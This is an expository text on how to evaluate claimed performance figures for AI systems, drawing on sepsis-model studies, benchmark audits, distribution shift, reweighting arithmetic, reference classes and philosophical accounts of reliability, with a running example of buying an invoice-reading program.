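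A confidence interval also covers only some of the uncertainty. For the first sepsis model, Epic gave an AUC interval of 0.76 to 0.83, without a central estimate, based on three sites. Patel and colleagues list AUCs for 11 other sites, and all of them fall below that interval, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. An interval calculated from many patients at a few hospitals can be narrow and still be weak evidence of how the model will do at the next hospital.

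The review's average has the same limitation. Its pooled AUC of 0.65 has an interval of 0.61 to 0.70, but five of the 11 sites fall outside that interval. It describes the average across sites, but a hospital deciding whether to use the model needs the much wider range of individual results. Patel and colleagues advise readers to look at the full range. They also warn that researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, in which case even 0.65 could be too high.

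Nine of those sites were in a single study of more than 800,000 encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people, and that the model might be most useful in hospitals whose patients are less severely ill. But sepsis is also rarer in those hospitals, which by itself lowers the predictive value. A hospital would have to calculate which effect is larger.

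The number of cases can also be misleading if most of them are easy. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission to the hospital, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Under the research definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89 over all encounters but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Ranking a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis raises a model's AUC, even though doctors don't need help making that distinction.

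This may partly explain why the first version performed far better at some sites than it had in Michigan in 2021, where its AUC was 0.63. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran it alongside the second version and obtained AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Their study included emergency visits, many of which lasted only a few hours. It also used a different definition of sepsis, so the figures are not directly comparable.

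### How many attempts came before the reported one

Developers usually build several variants of a system and release the one that scores best. That variant's score is too high on average, even if everyone was honest, because the best result is usually due partly to luck.

Suppose the invoice seller built ten variants that were all exactly 88% accurate and tested each on 500 invoices. The standard deviation of each score, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

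√(0.88 × 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.0145,

or 1.45 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant would therefore score about 2.2 points too high, and the seller would typically report just over 90% for a program that is right 88% of the time. If the reported 88% were itself the best of ten, the true accuracy would probably be a little under 86%.

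The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 0.8 points for two to about 3.6 points for a hundred. It shrinks with a larger test set, falling to 0.7 points for ten variants tested on 5,000 invoices. It is also smaller if the variants tend to fail on the same invoices, as they often will when the seller tests them all on one set, because their scores then rise and fall together. If some variants really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real.

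*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to vote between two anonymous answers. A few companies could test several variants in private and choose which scores to make public. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores independent, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's variants were presumably not equally good, so this calculation can't show how much any published score was inflated.

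The seller can avoid this bias, however many variants there were, by picking the best variant on one set of invoices, testing only that variant on a fresh set, and reporting the second score whatever it turns out to be. The buyer should therefore ask whether the 500 invoices had any part in choosing the version for sale. Whether to believe the answer depends partly on what the seller stands to lose by lying.

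### What help the model had

A performance figure often describes a model together with the people and software around it. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina. The study associated Epic's system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That figure reflects both the model's predictions and the work of the staff who responded to its alerts, and the association may have other causes. A hospital with fewer nurses or a slower laboratory might not see the same benefit.

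Local tuning can also help a system perform better. All four health systems in the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues had tuned the second version on their own past patients, so their results don't show how it performs as delivered. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters for this, which a small hospital may not have. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning and found a per-patient AUC of 0.86. This is within the range from the four health systems, but it comes from a single hospital group.

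Extra software can also make a system worse. Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one so that staff aren't overwhelmed. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that bought the model based on the unmuted figure and then muted the alerts would be using an untested system.

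An AI model runs inside software called a *harness*, which passes it inputs, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember from earlier steps. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The foundation treats the first score as the fair comparison between models because each model gets the same harness. The second is a better guide for customers, but only if they will run Astra with those features.

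The invoice buyer should ask the same about the 88%. The seller may have straightened and cleaned the scans before testing, or given the program a list of known suppliers. If the seller's staff corrected doubtful readings, the figure partly measures their work too. None of this matters if the buyer gets the same help, which the seller can list among the conditions in the signed claim.

### Faulty test items and leaked answers

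Test sets contain mistakes, which can raise or lower the score. If 10 of the seller's 500 invoices have the wrong amount in the answer key, a perfect program would score 98%. Some of the 60 recorded errors could be correct readings, and some of the 440 successes could be cases where the program made the same mistake as the person who typed the key. The buyer can check by asking to see a sample of both.

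In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems in which automatic tests decide whether an AI model's solution works. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The proportion in the whole set is probably lower, since OpenAIFOCUSED on difficult problems. But even if the other 362 problems were sound, about 16% of the set would be faulty. OpenAI also found faulty items in SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark.

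The February audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is called *contamination*. A model that has seen a test item may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score then overstates how well it will do on new work. Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. When a test wrongly accepts only one solution, a model that remembers the published solution will pass, while one that correctly solves the problem from scratch may fail.

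Testers can reduce the risk by using material from after the training period. Dutta and colleagues trained their local copy of the sepsis model on encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on encounters from March to August 2024. This works when the tester controls the model's training data. If the invoice reader is built on another company's general-purpose model, the seller may not know what that model was trained on, and the training data could include any invoice that was ever on a public website.

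Near-copies of the training data can also inflate a test score. Most suppliers use one invoice layout for years, so if the seller trained the program on some of a supplier's invoices and tested it on others, the program may only have learned where that supplier prints the total. That would not help the buyer, whose suppliers are different. The buyer should ask for a score on suppliers that were absent from the training data, or test the program on its own unpublished invoices.

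## From the guarantor's test data to the place of use

When the buyer asks for separate scores, the seller reports that the program read 380 of the 400 printed test invoices correctly (95%) and 60 of the 100 handwritten ones (60%). Those 440 correct readings out of 500 give the advertised 88%. Most of the buyer's invoices are handwritten, so the buyer should expect a lower figure. The size of the drop depends on how the buyer's invoices differ from the seller's, and the buyer can calculate part of it.

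### When a test set can justify trust

Jacovi and colleagues say a test deserves trust if only a system capable of fulfilling the contract can pass it. They set three conditions. The test data must represent future cases, with correct answers and a realistic mix. Those cases must change little over time. The metric must represent the contract, so that a capable system scores well and an incapable one badly.

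The condition on the metric is hard to meet when a contract uses an everyday word such as "fair". Fairness has several formal measures, including equal error rates across groups, and Jacovi and colleagues note that no system can satisfy them all. A seller who reports a good score on one measure has therefore shown only that the system is fair by that measure.

Results from real use best represent future cases, but the evaluator can't choose which cases turn up, and the important ones may be rare. A test set lets the evaluator pick the cases, as the buyer did with its 50 awkward invoices, but a set picked this way is a poor guide to overall accuracy.

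### How the new cases can differ

A mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it processes in use is usually called *distributional shift*. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A private clinic with young and mostly healthy patients develops a program that predicts infections after knee replacement. A public hospital then adopts it for patients who often have other illnesses, and the program recommends antibiotics for people who don't need them.

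The mix of cases may have changed. If the clinic treated some patients with diabetes and the hospital treats many, the program has handled such cases before, but its performance on them now matters more. The invoice buyer has this problem with handwriting, and can measure the change with little effort by sorting a few hundred recent invoices into printed and handwritten.

The same input may also now have a different correct answer, which is called *concept drift*. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, recalls that fraud-detection programs used to flag people who suddenly bought garden equipment. During the covid-19 pandemic many honest customers did so, and the pattern stopped being a good sign of fraud. On invoices from the seller's test suppliers, the figure at the bottom of the page might be the amount due, while on invoices from the buyer's suppliers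 it might be the amount before a discount. The two pages could look identical, so the buyer would discover the difference only by checking the system's readings against the correct amounts.

Finally, the new setting may contain kinds of case that the test lacked. Winkler, Zsidai and colleagues mention metal implants, which distort knee scans and can make a ligament look unfamiliar to a program that detects torn ones. They recommend that such a program recognise abnormal scans and refer them for human review, though staff who get too many of these requests start to ignore them. A buyer can look for such gaps by listing the kinds of invoice it receives and asking the seller how many of each were in the test.

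### Correcting for a different mix

If only the mix has changed, the evaluator can correct for it by *reweighting*. This means multiplying the measured accuracy in each group by the group's share of the evaluator's own cases, then adding up the results:

expected accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + …

Here *a* is the accuracy that the guarantor measured in a group, and *w* is the group's share of the deployment distribution.

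| | Accuracy | Share of seller's test | Share of buyer's invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| Handwritten | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | | 88% | 74% |

The buyer should expect 74% rather than the 88% in its draft claim. The seller's figure was accurate for the seller's mix, and the program performs the same in both columns.

The 74% is also less certain than the 88%, because it depends mostly on accuracy on handwritten invoices, and the seller tested only 100 of those. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 80%, roughly twice as wide as the interval for the seller's own mix. The 500 test invoices give about as precise an estimate as 220 drawn at random from the buyer's files would. Testing another 400 handwritten invoices would reduce the margin of error from about six points to about three, while testing another 400 printed ones would leave it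 almost unchanged.

Reweighting works only if the accuracy within each group carries over to the new setting. It may not if the buyer's suppliers have worse handwriting than the seller's, or use faint carbon copies. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, describe such a failure in a program that looks for neck fractures in CT scans. It correctly cleared 94% of patients without a fracture on data like those used in development, but only 70% in a group of older trauma patients. The share of patients with fractures that it flagged barely changed, from 85% to 86%. An evaluator who had reweighted the original figures to match the proportion of fractures among the older patients would have expected only one false alarm for every five that occurred.

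The buyer can check the assumption by running the program on 50 of its own handwritten invoices. If the program reads about 30 correctly, the seller's 60% figure for handwriting seems to hold for the buyer's invoices too. If it reads only 15 correctly, the buyer should discard that figure. The margin of error with 50 invoices is about 14 points, so the test will reveal a large difference but could easily miss a small one.

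### How narrow the groups should be

The buyer could divide its invoices further, by supplier, language or type of paper. Each division gives a closer match to the invoice in hand but leaves fewer test results to judge by. Reliabilists in the theory of knowledge face a version of this problem. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. To say how reliable a process is, they have to decide which uses of it to count.

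Buijsman says the standard assumption is that every use counts, and argues that AI systems show why it can't be right. An image-recognition program may score above 90% on its developer's test data yet be wrong about most of the images it could receive. Many possible inputs are meaningless static, which the program will label as some object. It can also misclassify realistic photographs. In one experiment he cites, researchers rotated images of vehicles into unusual positions, and the program misclassified 97% of the possible poses. It recognised a motor scooter perfectly from the usual angle but labelled it a parachute when it was doing a wheelie.

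Buijsman proposes judging a machine-learning system's reliability over a limited range of uses, set by what the belief is about and how similar the inputs are to the actual one. If every possible input counted, almost no system would be reliable, and nobody could gain a justified belief from one. He thinks people clearly can, because many of these systems work well on the inputs they actually receive. When a program labels a picture as a dog, its performance on overturned school buses doesn't affect whether the user is justified in believing the label.

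Buijsman considers one belief at a time, while the buyer has to decide about a whole stream of invoices. The appropriate range depends on the decision. The buyer should use the 74% to estimate how many errors its clerks will have to correct in a month, but a clerk deciding whether to pay a particular handwritten invoice should use the 60%. Jacovi and colleagues make a related point about a program that answers yes-or-no questions no better than a coin toss overall. Users can still trust it on the kinds of question they know it tends to get right.

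Users don't always make this distinction themselves. Buijsman cites experiments with a program that predicted house prices better than people did for the types of house in its training data, but worse than people did for other types. Participants who didn't know how such programs work relied on it more for the types outside its training data.

Narrowing the range eventually does more harm than good, because the sample becomes too small. Suppose most of the buyer's handwritten invoices come from builders, and the seller's test included 12 from builders. The program read 9 of those correctly. The buyer now has two estimates.

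| Test invoices counted | Read correctly | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All handwritten (100) | 60% | 50% to 70% |
| Handwritten, from builders (12) | 75% | 43% to 95% |

The figure for builders is a better match, but chance affects it much more. If the true accuracy is near 60%, the standard error is about 14 points with 12 invoices and 5 points with 100. The broader figure is also off by any real difference between builders' invoices and the rest. Adding the squares of its two errors shows that the broader figure is the better guide unless that difference exceeds about 13 points (√(14.1² − 4.9²)). The buyer doesn't know the difference but can judge whether 13 points is plausible. Collecting more invoices from builders would be better still, and takes an afternoon if they are already in the buyer's files.

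### Cases that nobody tested

Reweighting can't supply a score for a group that was missing from the test. Suppose the buyer looks again and finds that 35% of its invoices are printed, 50% are handwritten, and 15% arrive as photographs taken on a phone. The seller tested no photographs. The program might read none of them correctly or all of them, so the buyer can calculate only the limits:

lowest accuracy = 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 63%

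highest accuracy = 63% + 15% ≈ 78%

The distance between the limits equals the share of untested cases. Sampling error in the two tested groups widens the range a little. The buyer could narrow it by assuming that the program reads some photographs, but the range would then depend on that assumption.

A small test can narrow the range of likely overall accuracy. If the buyer tries 30 photographed invoices and the program reads 18 correctly, its accuracy on photographs is probably between 41% and 77%. The range for overall accuracy then shrinks from 15 points wide to less than 6, running from about 69% to 75%. An evaluator with time for only a few tests should usually test a common kind of case that nobody has tried.

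The same arithmetic shows the value of a breakdown by group. If the seller had given only its overall 88% and the mix of its test set, the program's accuracy could have ranged from 100% on printed invoices and 40% on handwritten ones to 85% on printed and 100% on handwritten. Both combinations give 88% on the seller's mix, but on the buyer's original mix of 40% printed and 60% handwritten, they give 64% and 94%. If the buyer assumes that handwriting is no easier to read than print, the upper limit falls to 88%, which still leaves a range of 24 points.

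### The usual fall at a new site

Guarantors often don't report results by group, or the evaluator can't tell which groups matter. The evaluator can then only look at how much performance other systems lost when they were moved to a new place. *External validation* tests a system on data from a place or source other than the one used for development. *Internal validation* tests it on data that the developer held back from the same source.

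*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, by Yu, Mohajer and Eng, collected such tests for programs that diagnose disease from medical images. It covered 83 studies of 86 algorithms, and more than 80% of the algorithms did worse on the external data, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. Suleman and colleagues give the share as 81% and add that nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost 0.10 or more in AUC. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 is serious because the program then ranks a sick patient below a healthy one twice as often. The Epic Sepsis Model's AUC fell by at least 0.10 at Michigan.

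Suleman and colleagues searched for studies from 2022 to 2025 that reported both internal and external results, and found six. The median fall in AUC was only about 0.03. The table gives the internal result first in each cell.

| What the program reads | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT (COVID-19 or influenza) | 0.91, 0.90 | 87.9%, 83.4% | 87.2%, 91.2% |
| Prostate MRI (cancer) | 0.95, 0.91 | 96%, 95% | 68%, 67% |
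| MRI of the nasopharynx | 0.92, 0.88 | 79.5%, 74.3% | 91%, 92.8% |
| Brain MRI (multiple sclerosis) | 0.95, 0.93 | – | – |
| Neck CT (fractures) | – | 85%, 86% | 94%, 70% |

In the sixth study, of cancer that had spread to bone, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity suffers most, but their figures give little support for that as a general rule, since specificity rose in two of the four studies that reported it and sensitivity fell in three. The impression comes from the fracture program, whose false alarms rose from 6% to 30% of patients without a fracture. That study gave no AUC, so the median AUC fall of 0.03 leaves out the worst result in the review.

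Results vary more in *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026), a review of 264 studies of programs that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, brain scans, handwriting and other signals. The median accuracy was 95.3%, but only 20 studies had tested their programs on outside data, and only ten of those gave comparable internal and external figures. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. Among the six that reported accuracy, the changes ranged from a fall of 29 points to a rise of 1.8. Among the three that reported AUC, it fell by 0.11 in one, 0.20 in another, and between 0.07 and 0.12 in the third. In the tenth study, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65%.

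Diabetes models have also scored lower on external data than on internal data. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification* (Orozco-Romero, Pariona-Torres and Cornejo, 2026) reports that a program combining data from wearable devices, glucose monitors and genetics had an AUC of 0.96 internally and 0.90 externally. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* covers 110 models, only one of which had an independent external test. That model's AUC was 0.590 in one outside group and 0.523 in another, lower than its internal result and not much better than chance.

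Some reviews find little or no fall in AUC between internal and external tests. The pooled AUC in *Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* was 0.83 in internal tests and 0.87 in external ones. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* gives 0.839 and 0.830, and *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review of models for a facial pain disorder, gives 0.81 and 0.83. However, the internal and external averages come from mostly different models. The kidney review pooled 81 models in internal tests and 13 in external ones, and the external figure for facial pain came from only two studies. Developers may seek external tests mainly for their better models, so the averages could match even if every model was less accurate when used elsewhere.

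### Turning past falls into a discount

An evaluator might subtract the typical fall reported in such reviews from the guarantor's figure. Publication bias makes this discount unreliable, because researchers can choose not to publish bad external results, which leaves the published falls too small. Suppose the AUC of programs in some field falls by 0.05 on average at a new site, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and nobody publishes a fall greater than 0.10. About one result in six would go unpublished. The average published fall would be 0.036, and the published results would include none of the large falls, which matter most.

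Selective publication of good internal results has the opposite effect, making the fall look larger by raising the figure it is measured from. The ulcerative colitis review found signs of publication bias in the internal results. Removing one small study with an inflated score lowered the pooled internal AUC from 0.83 to 0.78. The two biases can occur together, and these reviews do not show which is larger.

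Pinto Neto and Pinho decline to estimate an expected fall from their ten comparisons because they consider the number too small and the studies self-selected, as researchers chose whether to report both figures. They think the direction of the change is more informative than its size. An evaluator can apply this by treating an internal figure as more likely too high than too low, and by checking whether the decision would still hold after a large fall as well as a typical one.

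Part of any fall in accuracy may come from an inflated starting figure. Pinto Neto and Pinho cite a critique of brain-scan studies in which researchers had divided each patient's scan into slices and put some in the training data and others in the test data. This raised accuracy by about 26 points. When no patient appeared in both sets, accuracy was only about 67%. A guarantor's figure deserves a smaller discount if the guarantor kept the patients separate in this way. The evaluator also has to check what the guarantor means by "external". In one of the Parkinson's studies, the test described as external used patients held back from the original group.

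An evaluator who lowers the guarantor's figure to allow for a fall in performance at a new site can count the same loss twice. If the figure already comes from an outside site, it includes much of the fall. Reweighting the figure to match the local mix of cases accounts for the part of the fall due to a different mix, so subtracting the whole typical fall afterwards will often make the estimate too pessimistic. A loss of 0.03 in AUC also can't be treated as a loss of three points in accuracy, because the two are different measures.

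For the invoice buyer, a discount taken from medical studies is only a rough guide, because handwriting varies between suppliers in ways unrelated to how scans vary between patients. If the suppliers in the seller's test also appeared in its training data, the 60% for handwriting and the 74% are probably both too high for new suppliers.

### Grading how well performance is known

By this point the buyer has several figures for the same program, based on evidence of different quality. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to grade that quality. The group, mostly from the US national laboratories Sandia and Los Alamos, grades an AI system from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: performance characterisation, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The grades apply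 to a system doing a particular task, so the same program can receive different grades from users who use it for different tasks.

Performance characterisation measures how well people know a system's performance, whatever that performance is.

| Level | What is known about performance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, or nobody can know it |
| 2 | Performance on at least one task similar to the user's |
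| 3 | Performance on the user's own task, from systematic tests, with at least one measure of uncertainty |
| 4 | Every relevant aspect of performance, the sources of uncertainty, and how well people do their work with the system |

Steinmetz and colleagues illustrate the difference with two systems. They graded GPT-4, used in ChatGPT, on answering nuclear science questions for an analyst who checks compliance with non-proliferation agreements. It ranked 7th on a public leaderboard and 32nd on a general science test, but it had no score on the kind of question the analyst would ask. The only public nuclear science test set they found had 100 questions. They put GPT-4 at level 2 because its good results elsewhere might not transfer.

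PhaseNet is a much narrower program that detects the arrival of earthquake waves in recordings from ground sensors. Researchers had trained and tested versions of it on Italian data, where it detected 80% of the arrivals, give or take five points. This earned it level 3 for detecting Italian earthquakes outside live operation. The grade means a user can plan around the 80% figure, even if they find it too low. PhaseNet got only level 1 for bias and robustness because nobody had measured how well it performs when conditions change, so an analyst in another country would have to treat the 80% much as the invoice buyer treats the seller's 88%.

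For the buyer, the seller's 88% is level 2 evidence, since it comes from a similar task on other people's invoices. Reweighting it to 74% makes it more relevant but doesn't raise its level, because nobody has tested the program on the buyer's invoices. A test on 100 of those, with a confidence interval, would reach level 3 even if the program got half of them wrong. To reach level 4, the buyer would also have to measure how many wrong payments remain after its clerks have worked with the program.

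The required level depends on the risk. A student with a science question may be content with level 2, and Steinmetz and colleagues describe level 4 as an aspiration for most systems. They also acknowledge that the criteria are partly subjective. At level 2, for example, someone has to decide whether the tested task is similar enough to the user's. They recommend that an expert familiar with the system do the grading, but for a new commercial product that expert will often work for the seller. The buyer can limit this problem by asking for the test results behind each grade and judging for itself how closely the test invoices resemble its own.

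## What the designer's methods and earlier systems show

The invoice reader is new, but its seller may have built other document-reading programs that already have customers. The buyer can ask how well the seller's products usually work, and can also look at similar products from other companies. These products can serve as a *reference class*, a group of comparable systems whose results set the starting expectation for a new one.

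### Choosing the comparable systems

No existing product matches the new one exactly, so the buyer has to decide which resemblance matters most. Suppose it asks other companies how well their programs read handwriting, and gets answers about three groups of programs. The seller's own earlier products read receipts, delivery notes and cheques. Eight programs from other companies run on the same general-purpose model as the new one, but none reads invoices. Twenty more read invoices, but their makers used other methods.

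| What the group shares with the new system | Systems | Average accuracy on handwriting | Standard deviation | Likely range for one more system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 3 | 75% | 5.6 points | 47% to 100% |
| Method | 8 | 62% | 10 points | 37% to 87% |
| Task | 20 | 68% | 12 points | 42% to 94% |

If the scores in a group roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for one more member is

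average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of systems, *s* is the standard deviation of their scores, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as *n* shrinks. The seller's earlier products scored 70%, 74% and 81%, which are close together. But with only three scores *t* is 4.3, so the range extends 28 points either way (the table cuts it off at 100%). The twenty invoice readers vary twice as much, yet their range is slightly narrower because *t* is only 2.1.

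All three ranges are wide and overlap, but their averages lead to different expectations. The designer's average gives 83% overall and the method's gives 75% when each is combined with the seller's score on print and reweighted to the buyer's original mix.

The best class to use for comparison depends on what causes the errors. If most of them come from the underlying model's difficulty with untidy letters, other products that use that model are the best guide. If they depend more on how carefully a company collects examples and checks its work, the seller's earlier products are the best guide, provided the same people still work there. As with the threshold in the claim, the buyer should choose the class before seeing the figures.

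Sellers also withdraw products that fail. If this seller dropped a fourth program because it read handwriting badly, the 75% average leaves out the worst result. The buyer should therefore ask about every such program the seller has released, including those no longer on sale.

### Learning which features matter

An evaluator with many past dealings can learn from the results which resemblances matter. In *Bootstrapping Trust Evaluations through Stereotypes*, Burnett, Norman and Sycara (2010) proposed a way for software agents to do this in multi-agent systems, where many independent programs delegate tasks to one another. Newcomers keep arriving in these systems, and an agent may have to deal with one that neither it nor any agent it knows has dealt with before.

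The agent records each past partner's visible features and how much it came to trust that partner. From these records it builds a decision tree, a series of questions about features that sorts partners into groups with similar trust scores. When the agent meets a stranger, it works through the questions and gives the stranger the score of the matching group. This generalisation from visible features is called a stereotype. It supplies only a starting expectation, which counts for less as the agent gains direct experience of the stranger.

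A company could do the same with its past software purchases. It might find that products worked well when the seller had allowed a trial on the company's own files, and that the seller's size made no difference. It would then expect more of an invoice reader whose seller offers such a trial.

In simulations by Burnett and colleagues, agents that had to work with groups of strangers cooperated better and earned more when they started from stereotypes. Sreenivas and Cohen, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Stereotypes*, examined when stereotypes help. They simulated a market with 250 sellers and 10 buyers over 500 rounds. In each round, every buyer chose one seller from a random selection and received a product of quality between 0 and 1. Each seller had eight visible traits. In one version of the market, four of these traits determined the quality of the seller's product, and in the other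 version none did.

When traits mattered, buyers that relied on their memory of sellers and used stereotypes only for those they did not remember earned 432 points on average. Buyers that could see every seller's true quality earned 458, and buyers that never used stereotypes did worst. When traits did not matter, the memory-first buyers earned about 12% less than when they did, close to what buyers without stereotypes earned. Buyers that always used stereotypes earned only about half a point per round, no better than choosing at random. A useless stereotype therefore did little damage unless buyers let it override their own experience.

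The simulation favors stereotypes in two ways. Where traits mattered, they completely determined quality, which no feature of a real company does. The simulated sellers also never tried to exploit buyers' beliefs.

### When the resemblance misleads

Once buyers favour products with a certain badge or brochure phrase, the makers of bad products can add it too, and it stops predicting quality. A feature is better evidence if a poor designer would find it hard to imitate. For example, a seller whose earlier products failed can still write "trained on real invoices" on its website, but it would struggle to name ten customers who still use those products.

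A new system may also be of a kind the evaluator has never dealt with. Player and Griffiths, in *Addressing Class Imbalance in Trust and Stereotype Assessment*, trace this problem to agents' sensible habit of returning to partners who have served them well, which leaves them with records of only a few kinds of partner. A decision tree built from those records will still produce a score for a stranger of another kind, but the score means very little.

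Player and Griffiths add two checks. The agent groups its past partners by their features and tests whether the stranger is close to any group. It also tests whether partners like the stranger still behave as they did when it formed the stereotype. It uses the stereotype only if both checks pass. Otherwise, it can compare the stranger's features with its own and assume that a similar agent will behave as it does. In simulations, these changes made agents' starting expectations more accurate and led them to choose better partners.

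The invoice buyer can make the same checks by hand. If it has bought only programs whose rules were written by programmers, it can infer little from them about a program that learned its task from examples. Even the seller's earlier products may be a poor guide if the seller used to train its own models and now rents a general-purpose one.

People can form false impressions of groups in the same way. Bai and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments with 2,404 adults and found that trying to earn the most reward was enough to produce inaccurate impressions, even when all groups were equally rewarding. A company that had one bad experience with a start-up and never bought from another could keep believing that start-ups make bad software.

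An evaluator without past dealings might borrow someone else's stereotypes, along with any prejudice in them. In *Stereotypical Trust and Bias in Dynamic Multiagent Systems* (2013), Burnett and colleagues let agents share stereotypes and argued that the method can also help an agent detect bias in the opinions it receives. Player and Griffiths explain that the bias can be in how agents perceive results or in how they behave towards particular partners. For example, a reviewer with biased perception may mark down every small seller, including those whose products work. If the bias is in a seller's behaviour, such as giving large customers faster help, those customers may praise it sincerely, but a small buyer shouldn't expect the same service.

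A stereotype can even lead the other party to behave worse. *Cooperation and trust in the presence of bias* analyses a repeated game in which two players gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. One player's stereotypical bias can by itself give others a reason to cheat. For example, a seller that expects the buyer to distrust it whatever it does has less reason to take care over the product.

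### Reasons to believe a computer's results

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how often the process behind it produces true beliefs, but an evaluator can't count this for a system with no track record. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed *computational reliabilism* to explain how people can be justified in believing a computer's results when they can't follow its workings. They named four sources of evidence that a computational process is reliable: verification and validation methods, robustness analysis (checking that results hold up when conditions change), a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge. An evaluator of a new system lacks the history but may have the other three.

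In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán sorts such evidence into three broader kinds of *reliability indicator*. The first kind is technical, such as how the developers collected the data and wrote the program. The second concerns the scientific theories and practices behind the program, and the third concerns the debate through which a community comes to accept it. Durán says that no indicator guarantees reliability and that how much each one matters depends on the context.

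A face-recognition experiment shows why Durán wants more than a good test score. In 2016, two computer scientists trained a program on more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 730 of which showed people who were wanted for crimes or had been convicted. The program reached an AUC of 0.954 in telling these faces from the rest. As a check, the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result wasn't due to chance. Durán accepts that the program sorted the photographs well but denies that this justifies believing that someone is a criminal, because nothing supports inferring crime from a face.

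An evaluator can use the example without settling what counts as justification. Someone who knows the task can tell whether the input contains the answer. An invoice normally includes the amount due, so a program that reads it could work for any supplier. A face doesn't show whether someone has a criminal record, so if a program scores well at predicting this from photographs, the score probably reflects something peculiar to that set and is unlikely to hold for other photographs.

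Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism leaves out the person who has to decide. Their example is a robot that explores dangerous buildings for the emergency services. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the program's limits stays cautious. The novice therefore forms beliefs less reliably from the same output. An evaluator has to judge the system together with the people who will use it.

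Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the theory gives no threshold for how often a process must be right to count as reliable. The threshold should rise with the moral stakes, and it may differ between false alarms and missed dangers. The police officer who sends the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory cannot examine the validation methods herself, since hundreds of developers may have contributed to the program. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that most users have to depend on certification by people who can examine it.

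Computational reliabilism is therefore more useful for working out what to ask for than for deciding whether to trust a system. The invoice buyer can ask how the seller validated the program and how the program handled poor scans. The buyer still has to decide how much evidence is enough and whether they are competent to judge the answers.

### Testing behaviour or understanding the system

Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, uses this example to argue that an evaluator should find out how a system behaves but needn't understand its inner logic. Like Jacovi and colleagues, Shen starts from a contract, which specifies the tasks, the data the system will face and what counts as success. The evaluator then collects *behaviour certificates*, pieces of evidence about the system's behaviour, and uses them to judge how likely the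 system is to fulfil the contract.

A certificate can be a test on unfamiliar data, a test on a different task, or a mathematical proof that a given design must behave in a certain way. Shen would grade each one on whether it is correct, relevant to the contract and easy to understand. An evaluator with plenty of cases from the contract can measure performance on them directly, but otherwise has to infer it from substitutes, as the invoice buyer does from the seller's 500 test invoices.

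Shen claims that being able to run a system at will is necessary and sufficient for trusting it, while understanding how it works is neither. The argument treats an AI system as a deterministic tool, which always gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who can run it can observe how it behaves. An explanation of how the system works may be wrong, and a simple model that everyone understands may perform worse than a complex one that nobody understands.

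The claim that runs are necessary seems too strong unless other people's runs count, since patients rely on electrocardiograms they have never operated. A buyer who has only the seller's account of a program's tests has to trust the seller as well as the program, which Shen treats as a separate problem.

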